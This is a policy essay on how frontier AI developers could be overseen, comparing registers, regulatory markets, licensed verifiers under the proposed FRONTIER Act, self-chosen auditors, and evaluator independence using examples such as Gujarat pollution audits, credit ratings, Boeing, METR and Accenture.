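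This objection has become stronger since Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly proposed their register in 2023, when no state had such a law. A register would add less now, but it would still be useful. The state reports don't have to give a model's computing power or number of parameters, and companies write them in their own formats. They come out at release, which leaves officials no time to ask questions beforehand. The state laws also put no duty on buyers, so a foreign developer with no American office has less reason to comply.

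The choice between state and federal disclosure rules also affects who can weaken them. If a federal register replaced the state rules, a single Congress or a captured agency could remove the only source of information. According to Broadband Breakfast, the proposal in Trahan's November summary would instead leave stronger state laws in force. A register added to those laws could only increase what officials know. It would duplicate some work, but Congress could reduce this by accepting a state filing for any question it already covers.

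### Mistaking registration for approval

McKernon and colleagues suggest giving registered developers a digital certificate and a logo to show the public. A customer could easily take the logo to mean that officials had found the model safe, when they had checked only that the form was complete.

American regulators have dealt before with the risk that people mistake registration for approval. A company that sells shares to the public must state in its prospectus that the Securities and Exchange Commission has not approved them, and a maker of medical devices may not suggest that registering with the Food and Drug Administration amounts to approval. An AI register could copy both rules and do without a logo, which buyers don't need if they can look up a registration number.

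A disclaimer that registration does not imply approval is less convincing if officials can suspend dangerous models. Once they suspend one, customers will reasonably assume that officials have reviewed the others and found nothing alarming, when they may not have reviewed them at all. Stating when an official last reviewed each entry, or that nobody has, would be more honest than a general disclaimer.

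### When a register would help the leading companies

The registration form itself is unlikely to keep anyone out of the market. How the rest of the scheme treats companies below the threshold matters more. McKernon and colleagues expect developers to assure large customers either that a model is registered or that it demonstrably doesn't need to be. An exempt start-up might therefore have to prove its exemption in every sale, while a leading company would only have to quote its registration number. Letting buyers rely on a one-line declaration from the seller would prevent this. Keeping the threshold close to the frontier would also place the duty to register mainly on the leading companies.

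Fees could matter slightly. FRONTIER would make large developers pay for the register but doesn't say how to divide the bill. If the register cost $2 million a year and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $200,000. That is 1.2% of revenue for a company that only just met the revenue test, at about $17 million a year. That company would also be spending over $300 million a year on AI, so the fee wouldn't decide whether it survived. Charging in proportion to revenue would still be fairer.

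Confidentiality helps the leading developers keep their methods from competitors, and it would help start-ups in the same way if they had to register. Registration would restrain the leaders more if antitrust officials could also read the entries, which would show how much computing each company controls and where it gets its data. But companies would then disclose less, so Congress would have to choose between detailed entries that only safety officials can read and less detailed ones that more agencies can use.

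The choice of agency affects how firmly the duty is enforced. CAISI has the relevant expertise, but it tests models under voluntary agreements and might hesitate to fine a company whose cooperation it needs. A separate enforcement office, or the attorney general, would depend less on that cooperation.

Of the powers a register could give officials, the power to suspend models could do the most to entrench the leading companies. In the example of Northgate's model Heron, officials acted because a competing developer told them about a dangerous ability. The companies with the largest testing teams will send in most such warnings, and many will be about models that compete with their own. Officials who can't repeat a test themselves will have to either trust the company that ran it or ignore a warning that may be true.

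## Proposals for private and multi-stakeholder regulators

Officials who can't repeat a developer's tests could rely on an outside body to do it. Several proposals would give private or multi-stakeholder bodies much of a regulator's work. Supporters expect such bodies to attract experts who would not work for a government salary, and to change their tests faster than an agency can change a rule. They also argue that several bodies would be harder for an industry to capture than one.

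### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed regulatory markets for AI in 2019, when Clark worked for OpenAI and Hadfield advised it. Clark later co-founded Anthropic. In the 2026 restatement, Hadfield starts from the fact that officials don't know enough to write technical requirements for AI. They leave the task to companies and industry-led standards committees, which then also decide how much risk is acceptable, although that choice ought to belong to governments. A regulatory market would separate the two decisions:

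1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators whose methods it expects to achieve that outcome.
3. Each developer must hire one of them. The private regulator turns the outcome into tests and procedures, checks the developer against them, and charges a fee.
4. A developer in good standing with its regulator is in good standing with the government. A developer without one faces penalties.
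5. The government keeps checking the private regulators, and suspends or revokes the licence of any that fall short.

Hadfield compares the scheme with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private membership body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve. It can fine a firm or put it out of business by expelling it. FINRA therefore shows that a private body can hold real power over an industry under public supervision. But it has no competitors, and Hadfield cites scholars who think it has come to resemble a government agency.

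Competition among regulators matters to Hadfield because nobody yet knows how to test advanced AI well. Competing regulators would have a reason to invest in better and cheaper tests, and they could raise money from investors or, if they were non-profits, from donors. For competition to work, developers would need an easy way to move their records between regulators, and each field would need enough customers to support several regulators.

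In July 2026, the Trump administration considered a watchdog modelled on FINRA, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The accord that Trump signed with the companies in September did not create one.

### Two ways to test for the same danger

One outcome Hadfield suggests is that a model should make it no easier for a non-state group to develop a biological weapon than existing non-AI tools do. Suppose the government adopts this outcome and licenses two regulators, Alder and Birch. Northgate, a fictional developer whose model is called Heron, has to hire one of them.

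Alder asks 60 volunteers with some training in biology to plan the production of a harmless microbe, which involves many of the same steps as producing a dangerous one. Half of them can use the internet, and the other half can also use Heron. Of the 30 people in each group, six succeed in the first (20%) and nine in the second (30%). Heron may have helped, but with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. Alder tells Northgate to add safeguards or pay for a larger trial.

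Birch's experts write 500 questions about laboratory problems and check, without using volunteers, whether Heron answers them better than a web search would. Birch also requires Northgate to block dangerous conversations and look for users who try to get around the block. This takes two weeks instead of three months and costs a quarter as much, so Northgate hires Birch.

Birch may be more efficient than Alder, or just more lenient, and the scheme depends on someone being able to tell which. Hadfield argues that governments can judge results even when they don't know the best method of achieving them. That is true of driverless cars, which crash often enough for officials to compare accident rates, but much less true of biological weapons, because ten years without an attack would be consistent with either excellent or useless tests. Officials would have to judge the tests instead, which takes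 some of the expertise they weren't supposed to need.

But they would need less of it than if they tested every model themselves. Officials could run one large trial of their own each year on a model that a private regulator had already passed. If 20% of 300 people succeeded without Heron and 32% of another 300 succeeded with it, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. Birch would then have to improve its methods or lose its licence, and Northgate would have to move to Alder. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, suggests a similar division of work, in which CAISI would develop shared testing methods and other officials would handle licences and enforcement.

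### Certification in return for protection from lawsuits

Under Dean Ball's 2025 framework, the government would license private bodies to write safety and security standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members regularly and certify those that met its standards. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model, but would lose that protection if it broke the standards. If the government revoked a body's licence for ignoring violations, every developer it had certified would lose protection, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless certifiers.

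For example, a criminal might use a certified model to write software that shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could sue the criminal but not the developer. If the developer thought it had a 1% chance each year of losing a $2 billion lawsuit like this, the protection would be worth about $20 million a year, and a $5 million certificate would be good value. A developer that expected to win such cases anyway would have little reason to join. The hospital would also bear a loss that the developer might otherwise have paid for. The public therefore gains only if certification prevents more harm than the threat of lawsuits would have.

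California considered a similar exchange in 2025. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, would have let the attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate Appropriations Committee that year. SB 53, which California did pass in 2025, includes neither private certifiers nor protection from lawsuits.

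States have tried parts of this exchange in other fields. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies that follow a recognised cybersecurity standard a defence against data breach lawsuits. But Ohio does not license private bodies to write or certify the standard, which is the part of Ball's plan that would be new.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would use licensed, competing private bodies called independent verification organisations, much as Hadfield and Clark proposed. The largest developers would have to hire one, so the bill doesn't need to offer them protection from lawsuits as an incentive. It would instead give the verifiers nearly complete protection from lawsuits.

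To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe its tests, its staff and subcontractors, and how it would keep up with changes in the technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate, and could ask expert panels for advice.

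Congress would set the goal, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if the expected benefits of a model outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is looser than Hadfield's bioweapons outcome. Suppose a model is expected to bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass. Under Hadfield's outcome, its benefits would not count, and it would fail if it made a biological weapon easier to develop. FRONTIER's verifiers would have to estimate benefits as well as dangers, and much of the information about the benefits would come from the company selling the model.

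An audit would check whether large developers had followed their own safety frameworks. Only very large developers would also have a licensed verifier judge whether the framework was good enough. King compares the difference to marking an essay, where a professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question but needs much longer to judge whether the argument is sound. He objects that a company with little revenue could escape the verifier requirement, as it could escape registration, however much it spent on development. He would apply the requirement to companies that met either the revenue test or the spending test.

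An assessment would follow a fixed timetable. If a verifier submitted a report on 1 March, the department and the developer would receive it at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes first. By 15 March the developer would have to tell the verifier how it planned to fix any problems. The verifier would then have a week to give its opinion on whether the plan was adequate. By 31 March the developer would have to send the department a summary with that opinion and publish a redacted version of the report. The next report would be due within six months. If the verifier learned in the meantime that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days.

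Verifiers could not stop a release themselves. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. Without such a finding, the bill sets fines for developers that fail to hire a verifier, give it access or file reports, but not for ignoring its recommendations. The department would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might address this. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the verification model, praised the bill but asked for government powers to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent.

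The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a good reason to put their concerns in writing, though it may also lead them to list every minor one. King also expects verifiers to compete on reputation, because no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer might be happy with a lenient one, so rigour would depend mostly on the threat of losing the licence.

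The system could not have started quickly. If the bill had become law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would have been due in late August. Developers would have had to hire a verifier within a year of the department licensing the first one able to take on work. If that had happened at the end of 2027, their deadline would have been the end of 2028. The revised bill would keep the verifiers.

### Audits in Illinois and at the White House

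Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, so there is no evidence yet of how well they work. The July FRONTIER Act might have replaced them before they started; the Office of Rep. Trahan named SB 315 among the laws its pre-emption clause targeted. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on AI auditing, called FRONTIER the strongest federal proposal so far but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready, Capitol Releases reports. The proposal in Trahan's November summary went further and would let stronger state laws stand permanently.

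The White House's deadline is much earlier. On 3 December the six signatories of the September accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA. Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what it intends, so an auditor could approve a weak control that worked as designed. The companies' minimum internal standards are not due until 31 January 2027, so an auditor hired by the deadline could also spend its first month without standards to audit against.

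Government support for outside auditors is new. Officials had distrusted the best-qualified groups, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. David Sacks had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience", according to Eastland in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*. Companies choose their own auditors under the accord, so officials' distrust has no direct effect. Under a licensing scheme, officials could bar the groups they distrust from doing audits.

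| Scheme | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who pays | Who can withdraw permission | What the developer gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulator | Developer | Private regulator; government can revoke its licence | Good legal standing |
| Ball's certification | Private bodies licensed by government | The same bodies | Developer | The private body, but only the certificate | Protection from lawsuits over misuse |
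| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Congress | Licensed verifier | Very large developers | Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Compliance with the law |
| White House accord | The company | Auditor the company hires | The company | Nobody | Public trust, and perhaps less demand for a law |

### Industry forums and mixed partnerships

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Only companies that develop frontier models can join. The forum is a non-profit funded by its members, and it can't fine them or stop them from releasing a model. It publishes guidance on testing models and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for safety research, with money from charitable foundations. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats.

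Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016, and it has since grown to more than 100 organisations, including universities, campaign groups and news organisations. Companies and foundations fund it. It has published voluntary guidance on releasing large models and labelling AI-generated media. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the partnership changed the attitude of its member companies.

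FINRA can bind its members because American law requires most stockbrokers who deal with the public to join. A company that left the Frontier Model Forum would lose access to meetings and shared information, but could go on selling its models. Congress could give the forum similar power by making membership compulsory, but the forum's founders would then have authority over any newcomer that wanted to compete with them. A compulsory body with mixed membership would reduce that danger if the companies could not outvote the other members. No country has set up such a body for frontier AI.

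### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and make recommendations. Belgium held one on AI with 60 residents in early 2024, while it chaired the EU Council. The assembly's recommendations did not bind the government.

Taiwan is the best example of such a process leading to a decision. In March 2024 the government invited randomly chosen people to an online discussion of fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to fake celebrities' faces. About 450 took part. They strongly supported requiring platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and holding platforms responsible for losses. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that imposed similar duties on online platforms. The discussion probably made the law easier to pass, but it is hard to say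 how much, since officials already wanted to act and few people publicly defend fraud.

Companies have tried public input too. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use, and the following year it added one principle based on that work, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models.

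None of these groups set a safety standard for frontier models, but they suggest a role for the public in the other schemes. A group of 100 randomly chosen people could reasonably discuss whether faster medical research is worth a small increase in the risk of a biological weapon, because that is a question of values. Measuring the increase is a job for experts such as Alder's and Birch's. In a regulatory market, an assembly could recommend the outcome before the government set it.

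### Several regulators at once

Authority can also be spread among public bodies with overlapping powers. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose its plan to become a more conventional company. After talks with both, it agreed in May 2025 that its non-profit parent would keep control. That October they allowed the restructuring on conditions that included a safety committee with the power to halt a model's release.

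One regulator can also act when the others do not. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI suspended the service in Italy. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after improving its privacy information and adding an age check. No other EU country had imposed a similar ban. Developers can reasonably complain that they have to satisfy the strictest regulator.

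How well multiple regulators protect against capture depends on how they are arranged. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 30% chance of being captured. If any one of them can stop a model, a developer must capture all three, which has a 2.7% chance of happening (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). In a regulatory market, the developer chooses which regulator to hire, so it needs only one to be captured, and the chance that at least one of the three is captured is 66%. Real regulators would not be independent of one another, since the same companies would lobby them all, but the difference between the two arrangements would remain.

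Hadfield responds that a private regulator caught serving its customers instead of the public would lose all its business, because the government would revoke its licence. Competing regulators would also have a reason to report one another, and fee income would make them less dependent on politicians for their budgets. Hadfield claims only that capture is "probably not higher and may well be lower" than with public regulators. Even that depends on the licensing agency, which a developer would also have to influence to keep a lenient regulator. The agency could itself be captured, though it would have fewer firms to supervise and could demand any information it needed from them.

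## Who holds private and multi-stakeholder bodies to account

The threat of losing a licence keeps a private regulator honest only if someone notices its failures and acts on them. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which a body must explain its conduct to someone who can question it and pass judgement, and the body may face consequences. By this definition, an auditor that publishes its method is not accountable unless somebody can reject its explanation and take away its licence, fees or access.

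| Body | Who can demand reasons | For what | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private regulator in Hadfield's market | Licensing agency | Achieving the outcome the government set | It loses its licence and so all its customers |
| Verifier under the July FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether the models it approved were safe enough | It loses its licence, but people can rarely sue it |
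| Auditor under the White House accord | The company that hired it | Whether the company's controls work as intended | The company can hire another |
| FINRA | Securities and Exchange Commission | Its rules and how it enforces them | The commission can reject its rules and remove its officers |
| European standards committee on AI | European Commission | Whether a standard satisfies the law | The standard gets no legal force |
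| Frontier Model Forum | Its member companies | Whatever the members want from it | Members leave or stop paying |

The auditor under the accord answers to the company it checks. The licensed bodies answer to an agency, which answers to elected politicians, so the public controls them only as well as the agency supervises them. Hadfield accepts this, writing that the integrity of a regulatory market "rests entirely on the capacity of government" to regulate the private regulators.

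### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when a company picks and pays its own auditor comes from outside AI. Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, requires its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. Each plant used to choose the auditor and negotiate the fee. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants, randomly assigning 233 to a different system and leaving the rest under the old one.

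Under the new system:

- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who received their assignments at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technicians went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeated ones.

Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit for particulates. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the heaviest polluters made most of the cuts.

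The experiment shows that auditors who lied under one arrangement can tell the truth under another, and that companies change their behaviour once auditors do. But it introduced several changes together, so it is hard to say what random assignment or central payment would have achieved without the repeated measurements. Parts of an AI audit are also harder to check than chimney readings. A second team can rerun a test on a stored copy of a model, but it can't measure whether a company's safety framework is adequate. Two honest auditors could disagree about that, which makes a lenient one harder to detect.

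### A model of competing regulators

In a regulatory market, private regulators compete, which might reward good tests or lenient ones. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models how government payments affect whether these regulators invest in good tests. In the model, good tests catch an unsafe company 60% of the time and poor ones never do, but investing in good tests leaves a regulator 1 unit worse off than one with poor tests. Companies see which kind of regulator they face, then decide whether to work safely. The government has 1.2 units per company to spend on the regulator.

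It could pay the 1.2 units as a bounty whenever the regulator catches an unsafe company. Or it could use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, which means paying the regulator from the start and taking the money back if it missed an unsafe company. Suppose companies work safely only when they face good tests:

| Payment scheme | Regulator with good tests | Regulator with poor tests |
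|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1 (nobody to catch) | 0 (catches nobody) |
| Vigilant incentive | 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |

Bounties fail because they pay regulators for catching unsafe companies. When good tests deter unsafe behaviour, the regulator has costs and no income. Regulators therefore learn not to invest in good tests, and companies go back to behaving unsafely. The vigilant incentive pays regulators for deterrence even when there are no unsafe companies to catch. In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, in which each tended to copy its more successful peers, bounties had a negligible effect. Vigilant incentives led many regulators to invest in good tests, though some became complacent once companies were reliably safe, and unsafe behaviour could then return.

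The result also applies to reputation. A verifier that wins customers or prestige by exposing dangerous developers is in effect collecting bounties, and it earns less when developers behave safely. The July FRONTIER Act is closer to the vigilant scheme, because a verifier keeps its business unless models it approved turn out not to be safe enough.

The model leaves out regulatory capture, the danger that worries critics most. In it, the government pays the regulators, so they don't have to please companies to win business. Bova and colleagues acknowledge this omission and expect companies in a real market to pay more to regulators who would judge them favourably. The vigilant scheme also works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed. In the model this happens automatically, but officials might never learn what an audit of an AI system's ability to help with biological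 weapons had missed.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies are an example of private checkers that compete for the customers who pay them. Banks that bundled home loans into securities chose which agency would rate them and paid for the rating. Many investors could hold only highly rated securities, so the banks needed high ratings, much as a developer under FRONTIER would need a verifier. A bank that disliked the rating it expected from one agency could go to a competitor.

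The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, called the three main credit rating agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown" in its 2011 report. From 2000 to 2007, Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities. It eventually downgraded 83% of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. A Senate subcommittee that investigated separately also blamed the conflict of interest in how the agencies earned their fees.

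Poor models and a belief that house prices would keep rising also contributed to the faulty ratings, so the ratings don't prove that payment alone corrupted the agencies. Evidence from corporate bonds isolates the effect of competition better. *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied that market as the third agency, Fitch, gained share from Moody's and Standard & Poor's. The two older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch was stronger, and became worse at predicting which companies would default.

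For most of this period, no official could demand an explanation from the rating agencies. Congress gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) power to register and inspect them only in 2006, and the same law barred the SEC from regulating how they arrived at a rating. Investors struggled to sue because the agencies argued that their ratings were opinions protected as free speech. An AI verifier that was immune from lawsuits and licensed by a passive agency would be similarly hard to hold to account.

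### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new aircraft, so it lets manufacturers appoint some of their own employees to approve work on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for their approvals but depend on the company for their salaries and promotions.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single sensor gave false readings. In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and said that Boeing had withheld crucial information. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which, among respondents who approved work for the FAA, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences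 of reporting it. The committee also described cases of FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own technical experts.

The FAA had the legal power throughout to reject the aircraft, so its failure differed from that of the rating agencies. That power was of little use because the people closest to the problem depended on Boeing, and some managers did not back the experts who objected. In December 2020, Congress kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act for it. Supervisors who interfere with those employees now risk penalties.

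### METR and Anthropic

Anthropic has adopted a version of this arrangement with outsiders instead of its own employees. Its main embedded evaluator is METR, a research non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR staff have company laptops, office space and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk teams, but not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified.

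David Sacks called METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", as Townhall reports. The fullest case for this view comes from Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, which makes these points:

- METR itself disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them.
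- Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funded the organisation from which METR emerged. Its main funders have invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works there and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.
- METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving financed.
- METR takes free use of the companies' models, which is worth millions of dollars.
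- It has about 35 employees, and Anthropic can end its access at any time.

The American Conservative says that Open Philanthropy partly funds METR. Gyges, though the harsher critic, makes the narrower claim that METR has mostly cut that tie and that the remaining money came through RAND. RAND's role in passing on the money is documented, but Gyges admits to having no proof of a tacit understanding that METR would receive it.

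METR says that it relies on donations, has never accepted funding from AI companies, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. It acknowledges using models for free and promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't remove. Its funders include charitable foundations, the British government's AI Security Institute and individual donors.

Both accounts can be accurate, because the funding rule METR describes covers companies and their employees, while critics mostly object to investors and friends. For example, METR's own list of supporters includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Townhall says directs the giving of Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. An accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit. If both accounts are right, METR doesn't depend on Anthropic's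 money but doesn't meet the standard of independence required of financial auditors.

Ties don't show how METR behaves, though. It has publicly criticised Anthropic, for example for basing a judgement about one model's risk primarily on a survey of 16 staff. In November it reported that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as in the period to October 2025, partly because AI was doing more of Anthropic's research. That report is weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic was already arguing that progress was dangerously fast. People who share Anthropic's view of the danger are unlikely to play it down. But they might trust Anthropic more than its competitors, and comparing METR's reports on several developers would be a good way to check.

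METR's president, Chris Painter, says the organization is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being", according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. By Bovens's definition it isn't, because the public can't question METR or dismiss anyone there. Its board and donors can, and Anthropic can withdraw its access. Redactions also limit what outsiders can judge. METR said some of the findings that most informed its November risk conclusions had been removed, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

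More money would not quickly solve the staffing problem. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that METR raised $71 million in six months but is struggling to hire. Its founder, Beth Barnes, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, explained that METR competes with the developers for staff. A new evaluator would recruit from the same pool of people, and many of its staff would have the same friends.

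### What Anthropic agreed with Accenture

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture's share is its own money, and Anthropic's may include spending on its own staff and systems. The claim that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion to evaluate its models therefore misreads the announcement. The $200 million a year that critics derive from that claim is not the price of an evaluation, and it is a poor guide to what a smaller developer would have to pay.

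Anthropic currently pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. ABC Money's *Accenture-Anthropic Deal Puts $1bn Each Behind AI Safety* (2026) reports that the two companies have also had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Anthropic's models into the businesses of Accenture's clients. A damning evaluation could make those models harder to sell. Accenture's annual revenue is about $75 billion, so even $200 million in fees would be less than 0.3% of it. But the evaluators work for Faculty, a much smaller unit that Accenture bought in March 2026, and Anthropic could be one of Faculty's most important customers.

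Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Direct payment to Accenture fits that principle less well than donations to METR do. Yet the controversy has mostly concerned METR, perhaps because marriages and friendships attract more attention than a consulting contract.

### Seats at the table

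Multi-stakeholder bodies avoid some of these conflicts by including people whom the companies don't pay, but someone has to choose those people. Companies can pass over their most persistent critics, while members chosen by officials may change with each government. Civil society groups could elect their own representatives, but someone must then decide which groups get a vote, and a company could fund friendly ones.

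Attendance costs money too. Suppose a standards committee takes up half of one expert's time, which costs €50,000 a year, and meets six times a year in different cities, at €1,500 a trip. A campaign group with an annual budget of €600,000 would spend €59,000, almost a tenth of its budget, on one committee, while a large technology company could easily afford to send ten people. The EU pays organisations representing consumers, workers, environmental interests and small businesses to take part in European standard-setting. These organisations can comment on drafts but not vote on them, so the funding solves only part of the problem.

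Removing members is harder than appointing them. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates website addresses worldwide, let internet users elect five of its directors in 2000. About 34,000 people voted, a tiny share of those it affected, and ICANN soon abandoned direct elections. Since 2016 its bylaws have made directors answerable to groups representing governments, technical organisations, the domain-name business and users. These groups can jointly remove individual directors or the whole board, though the public still can't vote directors out.

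The frontier AI bodies are less accountable. When Access Now lost confidence in the Partnership on AI, it could only resign, which removed a critic of the companies from the partnership. Under Hadfield's proposed regulatory market, government decides how much risk is acceptable, so voters can at least remove the politicians responsible. A multi-stakeholder body that only writes tests needs less democratic control than one that decides how much risk the public should accept.

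### How the remedies hold up

**Assigned auditors.** Assigning auditors has the best evidence behind it, though it was tested only as part of the Gujarat package. After the financial crisis, Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to study whether an independent body should assign raters to complex securities. The commission reported in 2012 and never adopted the idea. Among current proposals, SAFE AI comes closest to assignment, because it would put government evaluators inside the companies. FRONTIER, the White House accord and Hadfield's market all let the developer choose. Assigning regulators would remove much of the competition that Hadfield's market depends on. As a compromise, the developer could name three acceptable bodies and officials could draw one at random.

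Anthropic has said it wants evaluators' long-term funding to come from pooled or government money. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American financial auditors, is a working precedent, funded by a compulsory levy on listed companies and brokers. Pooled funding helps little if the developer still chooses the evaluator, because the evaluator's income then still depends on pleasing the developer.

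If people harmed by an incompetent audit could sue the auditor, it would have a reason to be careful even when no official was watching. The July FRONTIER Act does nearly the opposite, out of a reasonable worry that a verifier with a few dozen employees couldn't insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. Liability can also provoke a boycott, as it did with the credit rating agencies. In 2010 Congress removed a legal shield that had protected them when companies quoted their ratings in prospectuses. The agencies refused to let anyone quote the ratings, sales of new asset-backed securities stalled, and within days officials let issuers leave the ratings out. Making verifiers liable only for recklessness or fraud, up to a multiple of their fee, might avoid such a boycott and still deter the worst conduct.

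FRONTIER would give the department a verifier's full report and the public a redacted one. ARI also wants test results to be public. Publication was not enough in the mortgage market, because few people could check the ratings everyone could see. It works better when someone outside can read the full text, so sending the full report to the department matters more than releasing the redacted one.

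American law bars an accounting firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year. A similar cooling-off period for AI evaluators would make it harder for a developer to reward leniency with a job. People already move from AI policy to developers. For example, Dean Ball, who proposed private certification in return for protection from lawsuits, joined OpenAI in June 2026 as its head of strategic futures, as Hashim reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. Barring evaluators from hiring developers' recent employees would have a bigger drawback, because it would exclude many of the people who know how the models work. Hadfield calls for conflict-of-interest rules but doesn't specify a waiting period.

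One check on private verifiers is a government able to repeat their tests. The Gujarat reform relied on repeated measurements, and vigilant incentives need an official who can find what a regulator missed. ARI draws the firmest conclusion from this. It wants government to do the checking at first, approve private assurers only once a healthy market exists, and always keep the authority to act when they fail. The June federal draft would have had CAISI, which tests models itself, license the verifiers.

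The power to act on the findings is still uncertain. In June an aide to Rep. Trahan told Transformer (*The best AI bill yet may not get far*) that the bill would make companies do whatever a verifier considered necessary to reduce catastrophic risk, but the text introduced in July let the department decide when corrective action would be mandatory.

Repeating tests is also expensive for a small office. If five developers each released four frontier models a year and officials repeated the tests on a fifth of them at $2 million per model, it would cost $8 million a year, compared with CAISI's entire budget of $10 million.
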